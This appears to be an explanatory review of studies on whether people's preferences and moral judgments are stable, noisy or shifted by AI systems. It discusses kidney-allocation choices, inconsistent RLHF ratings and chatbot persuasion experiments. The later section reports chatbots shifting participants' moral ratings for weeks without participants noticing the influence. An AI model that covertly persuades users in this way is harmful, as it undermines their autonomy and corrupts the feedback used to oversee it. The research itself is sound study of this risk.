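This loop comes from counting the same evidence twice, so giving the assistant a better objective would not by itself break it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a three-round test, simulated people repeated each of the AI's reports up to three times without adding evidence. The training reduced the resulting drift and two related errors by an average of 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and 79 to 91 per cent in another.

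The method suits questions of fact, where a repeated report is no evidence, but it is harder to apply to preferences. If Bob repeats an opinion he got from his assistant, he reveals nothing about what he would have thought without the assistant, but he may still be telling the truth about what he wants now.

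## People who answer the same moral question differently over time

In the formal examples, the assistant always knows whether Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Real people's opinions are harder to know. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, published in November 2025, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Some participants chose between the same two patients ten times.

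Participants saw eight facts about each hypothetical patient: number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, past drinking, number of violent crimes committed, level of obesity, weekly hours they could work after the transplant, time spent waiting, and chance of rejecting the kidney. Each participant did up to five sessions of about 22 minutes, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who did all five took a little over eight days.

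Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The researchers analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients each time so that people wouldn't recognize the pairs. In the two easiest pairs, one fact favored one patient and seven favored the other, while in the two hardest, four facts favored each patient.

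### How often the answers changed

For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a participant chose the patient they usually rejected. On average, this happened between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often for pairs with more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, had found rates of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs over ten sessions.

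On the hardest pairs, where the rate was 20 per cent, people were about halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin. Somebody who tossed a coin ten times would get the less common side only 38 per cent of the time on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

The measure ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chose Patient A five times and then Patient B five times gets the same score as one who kept alternating, although the first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems undecided.

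### Looking for a change in how people decide

To find out whether people's priorities had changed, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. The model gives every fact a weight and predicts which patient the participant would choose. The researchers then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and calculated:

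model stability = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, the stability is 0.6. If a participant's priorities change gradually, models from sessions further apart should agree less. Agreement did fall as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

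Two models can also differ because 60 answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so even a participant whose priorities never changed would probably score below 1.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of different sessions | People | How they weighed the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
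| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same trend, but relied on more facts at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most facts, with weights that kept shifting |

"Unstable" here only means less stable than the typical participant. The two measures are also correlated (0.65), because erratic answers produce erratic models.

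The bottom group looks like the best candidate for a real change of values, but the reported measure doesn't establish one. The researchers report that these participants' weights moved further with every session, with a correlation of 0.74. They measured this by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next, a total that can never fall and would also grow if a person's weights fluctuated around fixed values. The researchers accept that this group may simply have answered more randomly, and note that it spent less time on each pair than the group above it.

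They also argue that the changed answers are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. But this would happen even if nobody's values changed. In the choice model the researchers use to measure difficulty, a person whose weights favor Patient A by 3 units chooses A 95 per cent of the time. This falls to 73 per cent if the weights favor A by 1 unit, and to 50 per cent if they favor neither patient.

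### Predicting later answers from earlier ones

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of AI model to predict the participants' choices. Two kinds were trained on one person's answers at a time, and the third, based on the language model GPT-2, was trained on everyone's answers together. One of the individual models was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and 11 points more often than for the two groups in between. The GPT-2 model made more mistakes than this model in every group, but its gaps were smaller, at 5 and 8 points.

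Those tests mixed answers from all the sessions, so they don't show whether a model becomes outdated. To test this, the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. The figures below are calculated from their regression for individual models trained on the first session.

| Answers | Models of different sessions | Error rate at the start | Increase each time the number of questions since training doubles |
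|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 13.9% | 0.4 points |
| Stable | Unstable | 23.2% | About 0 |
| Unstable | Stable | 14.0% | 1.0 points |
| Unstable | Unstable | 24.3% | 0.8 points |

In the bottom group, the error rate rises by about 3 points between the 10th later question and the 160th, much less than the initial 10-point gap between this group and the top one. The errors arose mainly because some people were hard to predict even when the training data was new, and only a little because the data got old. The rise in the bottom group ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points per doubling of the question number, depending on the session used for training.

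### What a frozen estimate would lose

A system that learned a participant's priorities in the first session and then stopped learning would therefore have predicted their choices almost as well a week later. But judging the system by its predictions treats every later answer as correct. If a participant was tired by the fifth session, a system that failed to predict their tired answers may have served them better.

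Suppose a person's later answer contradicts an earlier one, and a system has to act on one of them. If the difference is noise, both answers are equally good evidence, so keeping the earlier one is no worse than switching. If the person has thought about the question in between, the system should switch to the later answer. If somebody has pressured or manipulated the person, it should keep the earlier one. The system should therefore switch if deliberation is more likely than pressure. The likelihood of noise affects how much this decision matters, but not which choice is better.

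When noise is likely, the system can do better by asking again than by relying on either answer. If a person gives their usual answer 85 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers will match it 97 per cent of the time. Freezing an estimate is much safer after several answers than after one.

The kidney study gives some idea of how much noise there is, but it can't compare deliberation with outside pressure because it didn't track what participants read or whom they talked to between sessions. The two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been mentally tired, in which case their early answers are better evidence, or may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are. Among people who finished all five sessions, these two groups were the least accurate when they rated the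 importance of each fact, because they named more facts than they seemed to use. That fits with their taking shortcuts, but they may also have overstated how much they considered from the beginning.

### Carelessness, experience and persuasion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at these explanations more directly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They examined people's ratings of chatbot answers, a kind of data that companies use to train AI systems. In one dataset they found 44 cases where a person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, had made one up on the spot in 14, had misunderstood or misread something in 4, and had a real but unsettled view in 1. One rater gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These labels are the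 researchers' interpretations, based partly on whether an exchange seemed worth having an opinion about.

Inconsistent answers can distort a result even when a system averages many of them. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. This may be because careless ratings tend towards the middle of the scale, which makes a plainly dangerous request look milder. If so, a system that froze the average would keep that error.

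There is less evidence that people change their answers because they have thought about them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong summarize their research on dilemmas in which one person can be sacrificed to save others, which found no sign that people often changed their ratings because of reasons and reflection. So over short periods, a system shouldn't assume that a person's latest answer is their most considered one.

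Later answers can still be better if people have gained experience. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which 1,996 people rated AI models that encouraged a personal relationship to different degrees. The friendlier models were appealing at first, but the appeal faded, so a system that kept relying on users' first ratings would have stayed too friendly.

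Persuasion has the opposite implication, and two experiments from 2026 show how easily it can happen. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot tried to persuade them to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

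| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The small changes in the bottom row were not statistically significant. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the possibility that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again.

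The other experiment avoids the problem by assigning people at random to chatbots with opposing views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas again by themselves. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they favored rules, and by 0.98 in how much they favored good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

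A new opinion that lasts two weeks therefore doesn't necessarily come from careful thought. If a participant in the kidney study had argued with one of these chatbots between sessions, the resulting change of opinion could have looked just like one produced by deliberation.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could measure noise by asking people the same question twice within a few minutes, before their values are likely to have changed. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* uses this approach for people's values in life, which normally take years to change. The kidney study also repeated each of its six pairs within a session, but its stability score combines those repeats with repeats from different days. If people changed 12 per cent of their answers within a session and 15 per cent between sessions, only the extra 3 points would need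 an explanation other than noise.

To separate deliberation from pressure, researchers need to know why people changed their answers. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest that a system could point out inconsistent answers to the person who gave them. This should work well for careless mistakes, because a person who sees both answers can say which one was careless. It is less reliable when someone has been persuaded. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about cats and dogs, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence. If they had been asked to choose between their two answers, they might well have defended the one the chatbot led them to. A system would also need to know who had been trying to change people's minds, including whether it had done so itself.
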